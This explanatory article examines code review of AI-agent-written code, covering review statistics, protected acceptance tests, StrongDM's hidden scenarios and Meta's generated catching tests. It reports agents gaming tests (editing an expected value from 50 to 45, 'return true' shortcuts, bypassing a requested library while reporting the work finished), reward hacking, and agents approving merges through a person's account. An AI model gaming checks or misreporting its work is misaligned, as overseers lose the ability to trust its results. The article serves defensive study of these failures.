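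A larger survey by Newman and colleagues also has ties to a vendor. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, which sells AI tools for writing and reviewing code. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there. Of the developers who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 47% said it is now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said it is less common. About 60% said they receive changes that are too large more often, and 71% said their reviews now focus more on questions such as design and intent. A reviewer who focuses on intent might still ask why a bill changed, but would first have to notice the edited number.

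### What the review records show

Even before agents, many code changes did not get close review. *First Come First Served* (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects and found that people had left review comments on only 26,685 of them, about 12%. People may have read the other 88% without commenting, but the low rate of comments still makes earlier review practice a modest standard of comparison.

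*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from agents and from people in 2,860 public projects. In this table, the "author" of an agent's pull request is the person who ran the agent.

| Measure | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no human review, early 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
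| More than 20 comments per 1,000 changed lines | 27.8% | 34.5% |
| Only the author took part in the review | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Median time to merge, early 2026 | 2–3 hours | about 8 hours |

In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests with no human review, so the 12% in the first row is a large improvement. But reviews of agents' work are still thinner than reviews of people's work, and a second person joins them less often. Studies differ somewhat on comment counts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received more comments than people's, but the difference was negligible.

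Some of the starkest figures on missing reviews depend on which projects the researchers counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. But in projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. In those same projects, though, about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's work. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

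Individual reviewers may also grow more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents over seven months in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share of approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for pull requests by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

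Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got into the habit of inspecting less after many good experiences. But an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so the fall in comments may result from the rise in approvals. Agents also improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. The researchers had no measure of code quality that could separate these explanations. Their findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because projects can review more of their agents' changes while looking less closely at each one.

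Large changes seem to get the least attention. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analysed 77,949 merged pull requests and reports that those of over 1,000 lines received a quarter of the attention per line that mid-sized ones did. It also reports that 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the diff, and that 62% of approvals contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same projects in 2022. A wordless approval can still follow a careful reading. Reviewsaur also has an interest in showing that reviewers don't read changes, because it sells a tool that quizzes people about them.

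An approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. Over two weeks in October, the main code received 263 merges, not counting those by a dependency bot, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

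None of these records shows how many defects reviewers caught. The closest figures come from the review company Kodus, but they cover AI reviewers. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) reports 1.6 times as many findings per pull request in AI-written code as in human-written code, and calls these findings bugs. But developers implemented only 33% of the tool's suggestions. The rest may include both real bugs that developers ignored and false alarms.

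### Who should read what

Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a version of Linux, that still require a person to review every pull request. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that this used to be practical because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. But an agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

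Lamb supports human review but can no longer give every contributor a full one. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb now tries to put as much effort into a review as the author seems to have put into the pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) reports similar views from 239 practitioners, who were more willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a stated reason and evidence beyond passing CI.

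At the other extreme, *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) advises programmers to "stop reading diffs" unless the code is truly critical, and to have a model from another family review the work. StrongDM, a software company, forbids human review of its agents' code. Bun's reviewing agents could compare the code with the old program, but the AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment had no such reference and did poorly.

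An AI reviewer could probably spot the change from 50 to 45 if instructed to list every edited expected value, but it couldn't determine which amount the owner wanted unless somebody had written that down. AI review also doesn't seem to have eased the load on human reviewers so far. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, those who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than the others, and slightly more trouble by one measure. This may be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster.

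In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. If so, some of those problems are better handled elsewhere, such as in a design discussion before an agent starts. But teams can't learn from that discussion what the agent later did to the tests.

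Many companies read some diffs and skip others, depending on the risk. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structure and interfaces that other programs use. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some of Meta's code changes through without a human reviewer. For most AI-written changes, a model first predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer then checks that the code contains only low-risk edits. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers later reversed them at a third of the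 rate.

These figures suggest that RADAR is fairly good at picking out the safest changes. They don't prove that it reviews as well as people do, because it leaves the dangerous changes to people. RADAR never automatically approves changes from Meta's stored agent tasks with "test" in their names, because Meta wants people to oversee changes to its testing systems. RADAR's AI reviewer, however, counts adding a test as a safe kind of edit.

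### Reading the tests in place of the code

In March 2026 Doug Turnbull, a software engineer who teaches courses on search, argued that in AI coding the tests become the real source code, and the agent "compiles" a program from them. Programmers rarely read the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces, so in Turnbull's view they needn't read the agent's code either. Turnbull argues that they should put their effort into the tests instead, and add the missing test if the program does something wrong.

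This works well on the pull request above. A person who read only its test changes would see one line with 50 and another with 45, and could ask the owner which is right. That is probably quicker than finding the mistake in the code.

The comparison with a compiler fails for inputs that no test covers. A compiler has to preserve the behavior specified by the source code for every input, while 2<sup>998</sup> possible functions would pass the two original delivery tests. If an agent rewrites a program from the same tests, the new version can behave differently on untested inputs. Turnbull accepts this because agents usually fill in ordinary details sensibly and people can add tests for the details they care about. That is reasonable for a standard login screen but riskier for a discount rule, where the shop may not learn that a detail matters until a customer complains.

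A reviewer who reads only the test changes will also miss any fault in a pull request that changes no tests. When an agent lowered the free-delivery threshold and wrote `> 40` instead of `>= 40`, no test changed. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents changed no tests in half of the pull requests where they changed program code.

A more basic objection concerns who writes the tests. In *The Perils of Letting Coding Agents Write All of Your Tests*, Lyons argues that the decisions people made while writing tests did more good than they realised. To write a test assertion such as `== 50`, a person has to choose a case and work out what the customer should pay. If an agent writes the line, a person can approve it without doing either. Lyons describes the likely result as a 15,000-line pull request that raises coverage to 95% and impresses everyone but that nobody is eager to read.

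Turnbull asks only that people pay careful attention to the tests, not that they write them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people will pay that attention, and current habits support Lyons's side. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that 74% of reviewers commented on program code before test code. In projects that sometimes merged changes without human review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests for tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Some of this is sensible, since a new test can't break the program. But a team that relies on tests instead of reading the code still needs to read the tests.

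As a partial remedy, Lyons proposes having the agent describe each test's conditions and expected values in plain English. For the pull request above, the description might be "A customer who buys 55 dollars of goods with a 10-dollar discount pays 45 dollars." The shop's owner could correct that without knowing Python. But the agent's description could be wrong or make a loosened assertion sound strict. For simple tests like these, it would be safer for an ordinary program to copy the inputs and expected values from the test code.

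Even an accurate list contains only the cases somebody thought of. To find a missing case, the reader has to think about the shop, not just check each line.

### How much one person can read

The typical developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reviews code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Suppose a reviewer spends 8 hours a week, or 1.6 hours per workday, and reads 400 changed lines an hour. That reviewer could read about 640 lines a day.

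Suppose this reviewer checks the work of one colleague, whose agents submit ten pull requests a day averaging 200 changed lines each, or 2,000 lines a day. Ten is a little above the pace at Bashi AI, where a team of three merged about 129 pull requests a week late in the study, or nearly nine per person per working day. Reviewsaur reports that the typical pull request has 124 lines, but a few very large ones can raise the average well above that.

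Suppose also that 30% of the changed lines are in tests, that 10% of those test lines alter existing tests, and that 10% of the changed program code is in risky files, such as those that handle payments. These three percentages are guesses that a team can replace with its own figures.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 5 hours |
| All test changes and risky program files | 740 | 1.9 hours |
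| All test changes | 600 | 1.5 hours |
| Changes to existing tests and risky program files | 200 | 0.5 hours |

The reviewer has time to read about a third of the whole diff. Reading all the test changes would take nearly all of that time, leaving almost none for the program. If the agents wrote many more tests, the reviewer couldn't read them all. Lyons's 15,000-line pull request alone would take this reviewer nearly five weeks.

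The narrowest option takes half an hour and covers the edit from 50 to 45. It leaves about an hour a day for the most important new tests or for trying out the program. The other two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values or real data. One of them ran an agent's new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in CI.

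Reading by risk depends on choosing the right changes, and 68% of respondents in LeadDev's survey said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer scrutiny. A risk model helps but still misses some changes that cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which their model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes would include 6 of them. Nobody would read the other 900, which would be much safer on average but would still include the remaining 4.

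The savings may not last either. At Meta, lines per change roughly doubled in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as many changed lines. Another year of such growth would raise the 600 lines of test changes to nearly 1,900 a day, almost as much as the whole diff in this example. The 200 lines in the narrowest option would become about 620, which the reviewer could still just finish.

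## Acceptance tests that people own and agents cannot edit

A team that can't read every diff can still control a small set of acceptance tests, which check behaviour that a customer would recognise. Nobody may change these tests without a named person's approval. Agents may rewrite everything else, including the other tests, as long as the program passes this set. When an agent simplified the shop's checkout code, it changed an expected bill from 50 dollars to 45 to make the test pass. If the shop's owner had controlled that test, the expected bill would have stayed at 50 dollars and CI would have reported a failure.

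### From a refund policy to a test

Suppose the shop promises, "Return your goods within 30 days and get your money back." Nobody can write a test from this sentence yet, because it doesn't say whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, whether day 30 counts, or whether the customer gets the delivery fee back. The owner decides that the days run from delivery, that day 30 counts, and that the shop refunds the price paid for the goods after any discount, but not the delivery fee.

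The next step is an example in plain words. A customer buys two 20-dollar shirts with a 10-dollar discount and pays 35 dollars, including 5 for delivery. The shirts arrive on 1 March. If the customer returns them on 31 March, the shop refunds 30 dollars. If they come back on 1 April, it refunds nothing. Once the owner has approved this example, a programmer or an agent can turn it into code:

```python
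def refund_for_return_on(day, shop):
    order = shop.buy(goods=[20, 20], discount=10)
    shop.deliver(order, date(2026, 3, 1))
    shop.return_goods(order, day)
    return shop.total_refunded(order)

def test_refund_on_day_30(shop):
    assert refund_for_return_on(date(2026, 3, 31), shop) == 30

def test_no_refund_on_day_31(shop):
    assert refund_for_return_on(date(2026, 4, 1), shop) == 0
```

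Here `shop` stands for the running program. The tests buy, deliver and return goods through the same operations that the website uses, so agents can reorganise the code behind those operations without changing the tests.

Now suppose an agent writes this function, which the program calls whenever a customer returns something:

```python
def refund(order, today):
    if (today - order.delivered).days <= 30:
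        return sum(order.goods) - order.discount
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, but a customer who sends back only one shirt gets 30 dollars, the price of both, and can send back the other a day later for another 30. The shop has then refunded 60 dollars on a 35-dollar order. The tests miss this because they only cover returns of the whole order. To test the return of a single shirt, the owner must also decide how to divide the discount. If the owner splits it equally between the shirts, the right refund is 15 dollars.

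The tests also use plain dates, so they miss faults that appear only when the server and the customer are in different time zones. Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) describes a team that repeats its web tests in a fixed time zone, because date bugs can otherwise depend on where the tests run.

An agent can draft such tests, but a person should check them against the policy. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications in ordinary language. Even the best agent wrote faithful checks for at most 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others raised false alarms because they were stricter than the specification. A false alarm in a protected test is especially troublesome because the coding agent can't correct the test and can only change the program to satisfy it.

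### Keeping agents from changing the tests

On GitHub, a team can name the owners of files and folders in a file called CODEOWNERS:

```text
/acceptance/   @shop-owner
/.github/      @shop-owner
```

GitHub then asks the owner to review any pull request that changes these folders. The owner's approval is required only if an administrator turns on that rule (GitHub, *About code owners*). Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from a particular team for chosen files (GitHub, *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025). The second line of the example matters as much as the first because, if the team keeps both CODEOWNERS and its CI instructions in `.github`, an agent that can edit that folder freely could remove the owner or tell CI to skip the acceptance tests.

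With these rules on, an agent can't quietly change the 30 to 35. But the owner can still approve the change without reading it, and an agent with access to the owner's account can approve it without the owner, as agents did with Manji's account at Bashi AI.

Ownership also works badly when it covers a whole project. tianpan.co's *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces every outdated logging call and produces a diff touching 400 directories. If every directory has an owner, many people must approve a change that hardly concerns any of them. If only the acceptance folder has an owner, the diff needs an owner's approval only when it touches an acceptance test.

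CI can also ignore whatever a pull request does to the tests. Before running them, it deletes the pull request's copy of the folder and puts back the approved one:

```bash
git fetch origin approved-tests
rm -rf acceptance
git checkout FETCH_HEAD -- acceptance
pytest acceptance
```

This works only if agents can't write to the `approved-tests` branch or change these four lines. It also protects only the folder, and the test runner, pytest, reads settings from elsewhere in the project. An agent could use those settings to skip a test or replace the refund code with a mock, so CI should restore them too and check that the expected number of tests ran.

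Storing the tests in a separate repository that the agent's account can't write to keeps them out of every pull request. But any deliberate change of policy then takes two steps. If the owner extends the return period to 60 days, the new code fails the old tests, and the work has to wait until the owner updates them, even if that takes a week.

None of these measures stops an agent from reading the tests. An agent that sees `== 30` can write code that returns 30 for that order but is wrong for others. To prevent this, a team can use held-out scenarios, which are acceptance tests that the coding agent can neither edit nor read. According to *Dark Factory*, the documentation for a small tool called Sigil, the agent learns only whether each hidden scenario passed or failed, and the program that writes this feedback cannot access the scenarios' text.

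Scenarios can still leak, because the program receives a scenario's inputs when it runs, and an agent that can read the program's logs may find them there. Hiding tests also makes it harder to notice when a test is unfair because it requires something the request never mentioned. Some of the hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark had this problem.

### How StrongDM replaced code review with scenarios

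The best-known attempt to rely on hidden scenarios comes from StrongDM, whose software controls who can reach a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started an AI team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), published in February 2026, lists the team's two main rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it.

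The agents didn't get far until the team added tests. The agents then began taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which passes a narrow test. If a test checks only that Alice, who has permission, can open a database, a function that always returns true will pass, but it will also let everyone else in.

McCarthy's team considered broader kinds of test but saw the same weakness in any test stored in the codebase. An agent can rewrite the test to match the code, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. So the team turned to scenarios, which are end-to-end stories about a user. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test a model on new cases, and writes that the team "often" stored the scenarios outside the codebase. According to a StrongDM blog post, people define the scenarios the system must handle,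 and agents then work without human review.

The software managed permissions across other companies' services, so the scenarios needed those services too. Agents built working copies of the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, the messaging service Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes a visit in October 2025, when the three-month-old team could already demonstrate the copies and a swarm of test agents running through scenarios. The team could run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without hitting usage limits, and could try failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

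Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, which may respond differently each time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{observed runs that likely satisfy the user}}{\text{all observed runs}}$$

If agents run 20 scenarios ten times each and 190 of the 200 runs look satisfactory, satisfaction is 95%. That could mean that every scenario fails occasionally, or that 19 scenarios always work and one never does. If the one that never works is "an employee who leaves the company loses access", 95% is a terrible result, so a team using this measure also needs the figure for each scenario.

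McCarthy suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models had room for improvement. Willison put this at $20,000 a month per engineer and found the approach much less interesting at that price.

### What has come out since

Nobody seems to have published a defect count for the code that StrongDM's agents wrote, or a comparison with the company's earlier code. A security flaw in StrongDM's desktop application became public in 2026, but it is not evidence against the factory, because the security company SpecterOps had reported it on 30 May 2025, about six weeks before the AI team existed. Walker (2026), who works at SpecterOps, explains in *CVE-2026-4387* that the application kept login details in a plain file, so an attacker who copied the file to another computer could act as the user. StrongDM fixed the flaw in March 2026, and SpecterOps confirmed in May that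 the fix worked.

StrongDM chose to publish the code of cxdb, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations, and this gives a little more evidence. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied at Hacker News' *Building Attractor*, a reader who had looked at a few files for a few minutes listed errors that the program silently ignores, an 800-line block inside one function, and decisions that depend on the wording of the program's own error messages. The reader wasn't sure that any of these were bugs. Someone from the team promised to have agents work on the list and conceded that human experts could still generally beat the models. Another reader noticed that the instructions referred to a ready-made package that didn't exist. Running a scenario in which a new user follows the instructions would have revealed this immediately.

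In January, before it described the factory publicly, StrongDM agreed to be bought by Delinea. Ordman (2026) announced in March that the sale was complete, in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. By June, Taylor and Chauhan had left to start a company that builds such factories for others, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). It is not publicly known whether StrongDM's products still come from agents whose code nobody reads.

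Chauhan's own advice is milder than the February rules. In web.navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Chauhan still wants to keep the tests out of the coding agent's reach, but prefers to let obvious changes through and have risky ones wait for a person. Each pull request should include the plan, a run that shows the bug, a run that shows the fix, and a note on what remains uncertain. Chauhan also admits that a check can assert the wrong thing, that agents can learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and that copied services drift from the real ones.

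The two-person team in Accidentally in Code also requires human review at certain steps. An owner approves database changes, and before each release a person accepts any changes in how the pages look. After the release, a person signs in and clicks through the product. The team merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November, when it needed four urgent fixes, only one of them for a defect. The low number of urgent fixes is encouraging, but it excludes faults that could wait or that nobody had noticed.

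### Objections to StrongDM's method

Two days after McCarthy's post, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticised the method on several grounds, including its use of a model to decide whether a run satisfied the user. If the models that write and judge the code share blind spots, both may miss the same fault, however many scenarios are added.

Defenders on Hacker News replied that such a judge uses the product and sees what happens, which is much better evidence than reading code alone. A critic answered with the example of a feature that must be blocked in certain countries. The coding agent reads the user's country from a label that the user's own software sends with each request. The testing agent sends requests with various labels, sees the right ones blocked and reports success, although any user can get around the block by changing the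 label. Neither side tested this, but the example shows how a tester can watch the real program run and still share the coder's mistake.

A lenient judge also inflates the satisfaction score. Suppose 80% of runs satisfy the user, and the judge accepts all of these and half of the bad ones. Measured satisfaction is then 90%. A team can detect this by having people grade a random sample of the accepted runs, since about 11 in every 100 would be bad. Many scenarios don't need such a judge, because an ordinary comparison can check the result, such as whether the shop refunded 30 dollars.

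The copied services raise a similar problem. If an agent misunderstands how Okta removes a user, it may build the same mistake into both the product and the copy, and the two will still work together. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* reports that the team compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences. Willison reports that Taylor also required the copies to work with the most popular official client libraries, which other developers use to connect to these services. These are good checks because the libraries and the live services come from outside the team. But they cover only the operations that somebody tried, and the real service may change later. The team in *Accidentally in Code* avoids part of the problem by testing its payments against the real payment service, Stripe, in its test mode.

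Stanford Law School also objects that when the code fails, no person will have examined it. It asks whether the engineers, the AI company or the seller would be liable, and warns that people who stopped reading code years ago may be unable to explain or repair the failure. It concedes that agents may turn out to write better code than people. It also suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores, but it found nobody who had done so.

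Naming an owner for each scenario would at least record who approved the required behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the code is sound in other ways. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives agents bugs to fix, along with constraints of the kind a reviewer would insist on, and tests the fix and the constraints separately. Of 644 fixes that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke a constraint. A team whose acceptance tests cover only what a customer would see has to enforce such constraints in some other way.

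### What hiding a scenario can't fix

Hiding a scenario makes it harder to write code that works only for that scenario, but it doesn't help if the scenario is wrong. Suppose the owner's hidden test mistakenly requires a refund of 35 dollars, including delivery. The agents will keep changing the program until it refunds the delivery fee, and hiding the test makes them less likely to point out the conflict with the written policy.

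Hiding tests from agents also doesn't add a scenario that the tests lack. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild an interactive table as a library, a set of parts that other programs could use. The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. Because a library does nothing visible on its own, the tests ran on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use it. The agents never saw the tests' code, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed.

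| | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demonstration bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had no access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Agent had access but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Agent ran them while working | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agents had put some or all of the table's behaviour straight into the demonstration. One agent built no library and still reported that the table was finished. In another run, the researchers emptied the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because nothing used that code.

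The tests were correct, and their feedback clearly improved the table's behaviour. But the request was for a library, and the GPT-5.5 agent bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests. The Claude Opus 4.7 agent did so in two of six. No test used the library from a second program, and adding one would have exposed the problem. These results come from one task and two models that newer ones have replaced.

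Hidden tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the ones that agents can see. In *SpecBench* (2026), which has 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, the visible tests check each feature separately and the hidden tests combine them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* calls this reward hacking, meaning that agents pursue the score instead of the goal, though some of the gap could come from mistakes in combining features. Either way, a shop's hidden tests should include a scenario with a discount, two shirts and a partial return, not just another full refund with different prices.

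An agent also can't repair a fault that its visible tests don't reveal. In one part of *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 programs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests on the first try, so the model had no test failures to fix, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests. Across the study's methods and models, between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one.

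### What fifty passes out of fifty prove

Suppose the refund code passes 50 hidden scenarios out of 50. If it fails in a share p of real cases, and the scenarios are a random sample of those cases, the chance of 50 passes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. The largest failure rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

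So the team can say with 95% confidence that the code fails in less than about 6% of cases. After n passes without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Scenarios, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 50 scenarios pass, a shop with 1,000 refunds a month could still be getting more than 50 of them wrong. If one scenario fails, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 9%.

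The calculation holds only if the scenarios are a random sample, but people write down the cases that come to mind. Suppose 15% of real returns are partial and the code gets all of them wrong. If none of the team's 50 scenarios includes a partial return, the code can pass all 50 with a real failure rate of 15%. If the 50 cases were drawn at random from actual returns, the chance of including no partial returns would be less than 1 in 3,000.

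Running the same scenarios more often doesn't help either. StrongDM could run thousands an hour, but 3,000 runs of 30 scenarios measure only how reliably the program handles those 30 situations, so they don't justify the 0.1% in the table. The team in Accidentally in Code discovered what its own checks had left out when it launched its product in August. It needed eight urgent fixes that month, seven of them for defects, up from one in July.

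Once a product has users, a team can draw scenarios from its records, after removing personal details. Somebody still has to work out the right result for each scenario, because the old program's answer may be wrong. A random sample will contain few cases that are rare but expensive, such as a $10,000 refund, so the team should pick some of those by hand and leave the hand-picked cases out of the calculation.

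### Why hidden scenarios wear out

The bound also assumes that nobody used the scenarios to improve the program. But StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a process in which "the loop runs until the holdout scenarios pass". The agents learn something from each failure, and after enough rounds a perfect score is just the condition for stopping.

Suppose real use consists of 1,000 equally common cases and the program fails in 100 of them. A random set of 50 hidden scenarios will contain about five of these failures. In the worst case, the agents patch only those five cases. The score then rises from 90% to 100%, but the real failure rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%, well above the 5.8% in the table. The score would also be 100% if the agents fixed the underlying causes, which would lower the real failure rate much further. The agents can raise the score without reading the scenarios. In Ma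 and colleagues' experiment, test names and results were enough for every run that used them to reach a perfect score or come within one test of it.

Fresh scenarios can distinguish the two outcomes. A program that fails 9.5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing 50 new random cases. The team can therefore keep two collections of scenarios. Agents run the working collection as often as they like and get detailed feedback from it. They need that detail because two models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment repaired far more failures when they knew which tests had failed. The team runs the release collection only once, after the agents consider the work finished.

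If a release scenario fails, the team moves it to the working collection, where it helps the agents fix the fault and guards against its return. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for building AI agents from written specifications. The method hides 30% to 60% of the tests, including cases such as an order exactly at the refund threshold. In practical use, it makes a hidden test visible once that test has failed. The team has to replace any release scenario it moves. If it reruns the same 50 scenarios after the repair and they all pass, it knows the repair worked for those 50, but can no longer claim the 6% bound.

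This uses up scenarios quickly. A team that releases weekly and wants 50 new scenarios each time needs 2,600 a year. At five minutes each, a person would spend more than 200 hours a year working out the right answers. Releasing monthly would cut that to 50 hours. The team could also save new scenarios for releases that change refunds, payments or access rights, and use the working collection for the rest.

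## Tests written for a single change, and mutants that test the tests

Writing fresh scenarios takes time because a person has to work out the right answer for each one. Meta reduces this work by getting the answers from the version of the program that is already running. For each risky change, its system has a model write new tests, runs them on the old and new versions, and looks for differences in the results.

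In February 2026 Meta argued that stored test suites can't keep up with coding agents. Whoever writes a stored test has to guess which future changes might break the program. Many of these tests never catch anything, and others fail when somebody intentionally changes what the program does, so people have to investigate and repair them. This work grows as agents change the code faster. Meta therefore generates tests when an engineer submits a change and discards them afterwards, so nobody has to maintain them. An agent also can't weaken these tests as part of its change, because they don't exist until it has submitted the change.

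### Hardening tests and catching tests

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. A hardening test passes on the current version of the code and guards against later changes that might break it. Most tests in a stored suite are hardening tests. A catching test fails on the change under review. If it passes on the version before the change, it has found a difference between the two versions, which may be a regression.

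The pull request that simplified the shop's checkout code changed the charge for 55 dollars of goods with a 10-dollar discount from 50 dollars to 45. The test `assert amount_due(55, 10) == 50` passes on the old version and fails on the new one, so it is a catching test. The team can't merge it with the change, because CI would fail. The failure is only a candidate catch until somebody finds out whether the owner wanted the lower bill. If the owner did, the test is a false alarm. If the lower bill is a mistake, the engineer corrects the code, and the team can add the test to the suite as a hardening test.

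Harman and colleagues estimate that a test generator has about eight hours to produce its tests, since that is a common target for a person's first response to a pull request. Agents' pull requests often merge within a few hours, which leaves less time.

### From a diff to a question

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a method they call intent-aware. Applied to the checkout change, it would work like this:

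1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the diff, its title and its summary. Here the purpose is to simplify the code without changing anyone's bill.
2. The model lists ways to get this wrong, such as calculating the delivery fee from the price before the discount.
3. For each risk, the model builds a mutant of the old version that contains the mistake. In this case it replaces `delivery_fee(goods)` with `delivery_fee(basket)`.
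4. The model writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. A 55-dollar basket with a 10-dollar discount will do, because the old version returns 50 and the mutant returns 45.
5. The system runs this test on the new version. If the test fails, it is a candidate catch.
6. Fixed rules and several models filter out likely false alarms.
7. An engineer receives a short question: this bill used to be 50 dollars and is now 45, so is that expected?

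The mutant doesn't have to match the real mistake. If the new code had left out the delivery fee, the same test would have caught that too.

The simpler method, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", skips the first three steps and treats the diff itself as the mutant. The new version is assumed to be faulty, and a model writes tests that give different results on the old and new versions. This suits a change that should not alter the software's behaviour. But if the owner has asked to lower the minimum order for free delivery from 50 dollars to 40, the easiest test to write shows that delivery is now free on a 45-dollar order, which is what the owner wanted.

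The filters therefore matter a great deal. Some rules reject tests that failed for reasons unrelated to a bug, such as a badly built mock or a web server that was down. Others raise a candidate's score, for example when a value changes from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it. Models including Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also judge whether each change in behaviour looks intended.

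In a trial on 600 candidates, the models' scores reduced human review by about 70%. More than 98% of the candidates the models marked as false alarms were false alarms. Becker and colleagues point out that a filter that rejected everything would score about as well, because almost all the candidates were false alarms. They believe filtering by the models' scores discarded no real bugs.

People at Meta still decided which of the remaining candidates to send to engineers. They first asked the engineers about the change in behaviour without showing them the test, because engineers could answer such a question much faster than they could read test code. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

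### What Meta's "4x" counts

Becker and colleagues compared their two methods with tests from Meta's existing generators, which don't use the diff. A dash in the table means they give no figure.

| How the system generated the tests | Tests | Share that were candidate catches | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-products that happened to fail on the change | 13,001 | 0.2% | – |
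| Hardening tests that only had to pass | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening tests that had to add coverage | 1,440 | 0.9% | – |
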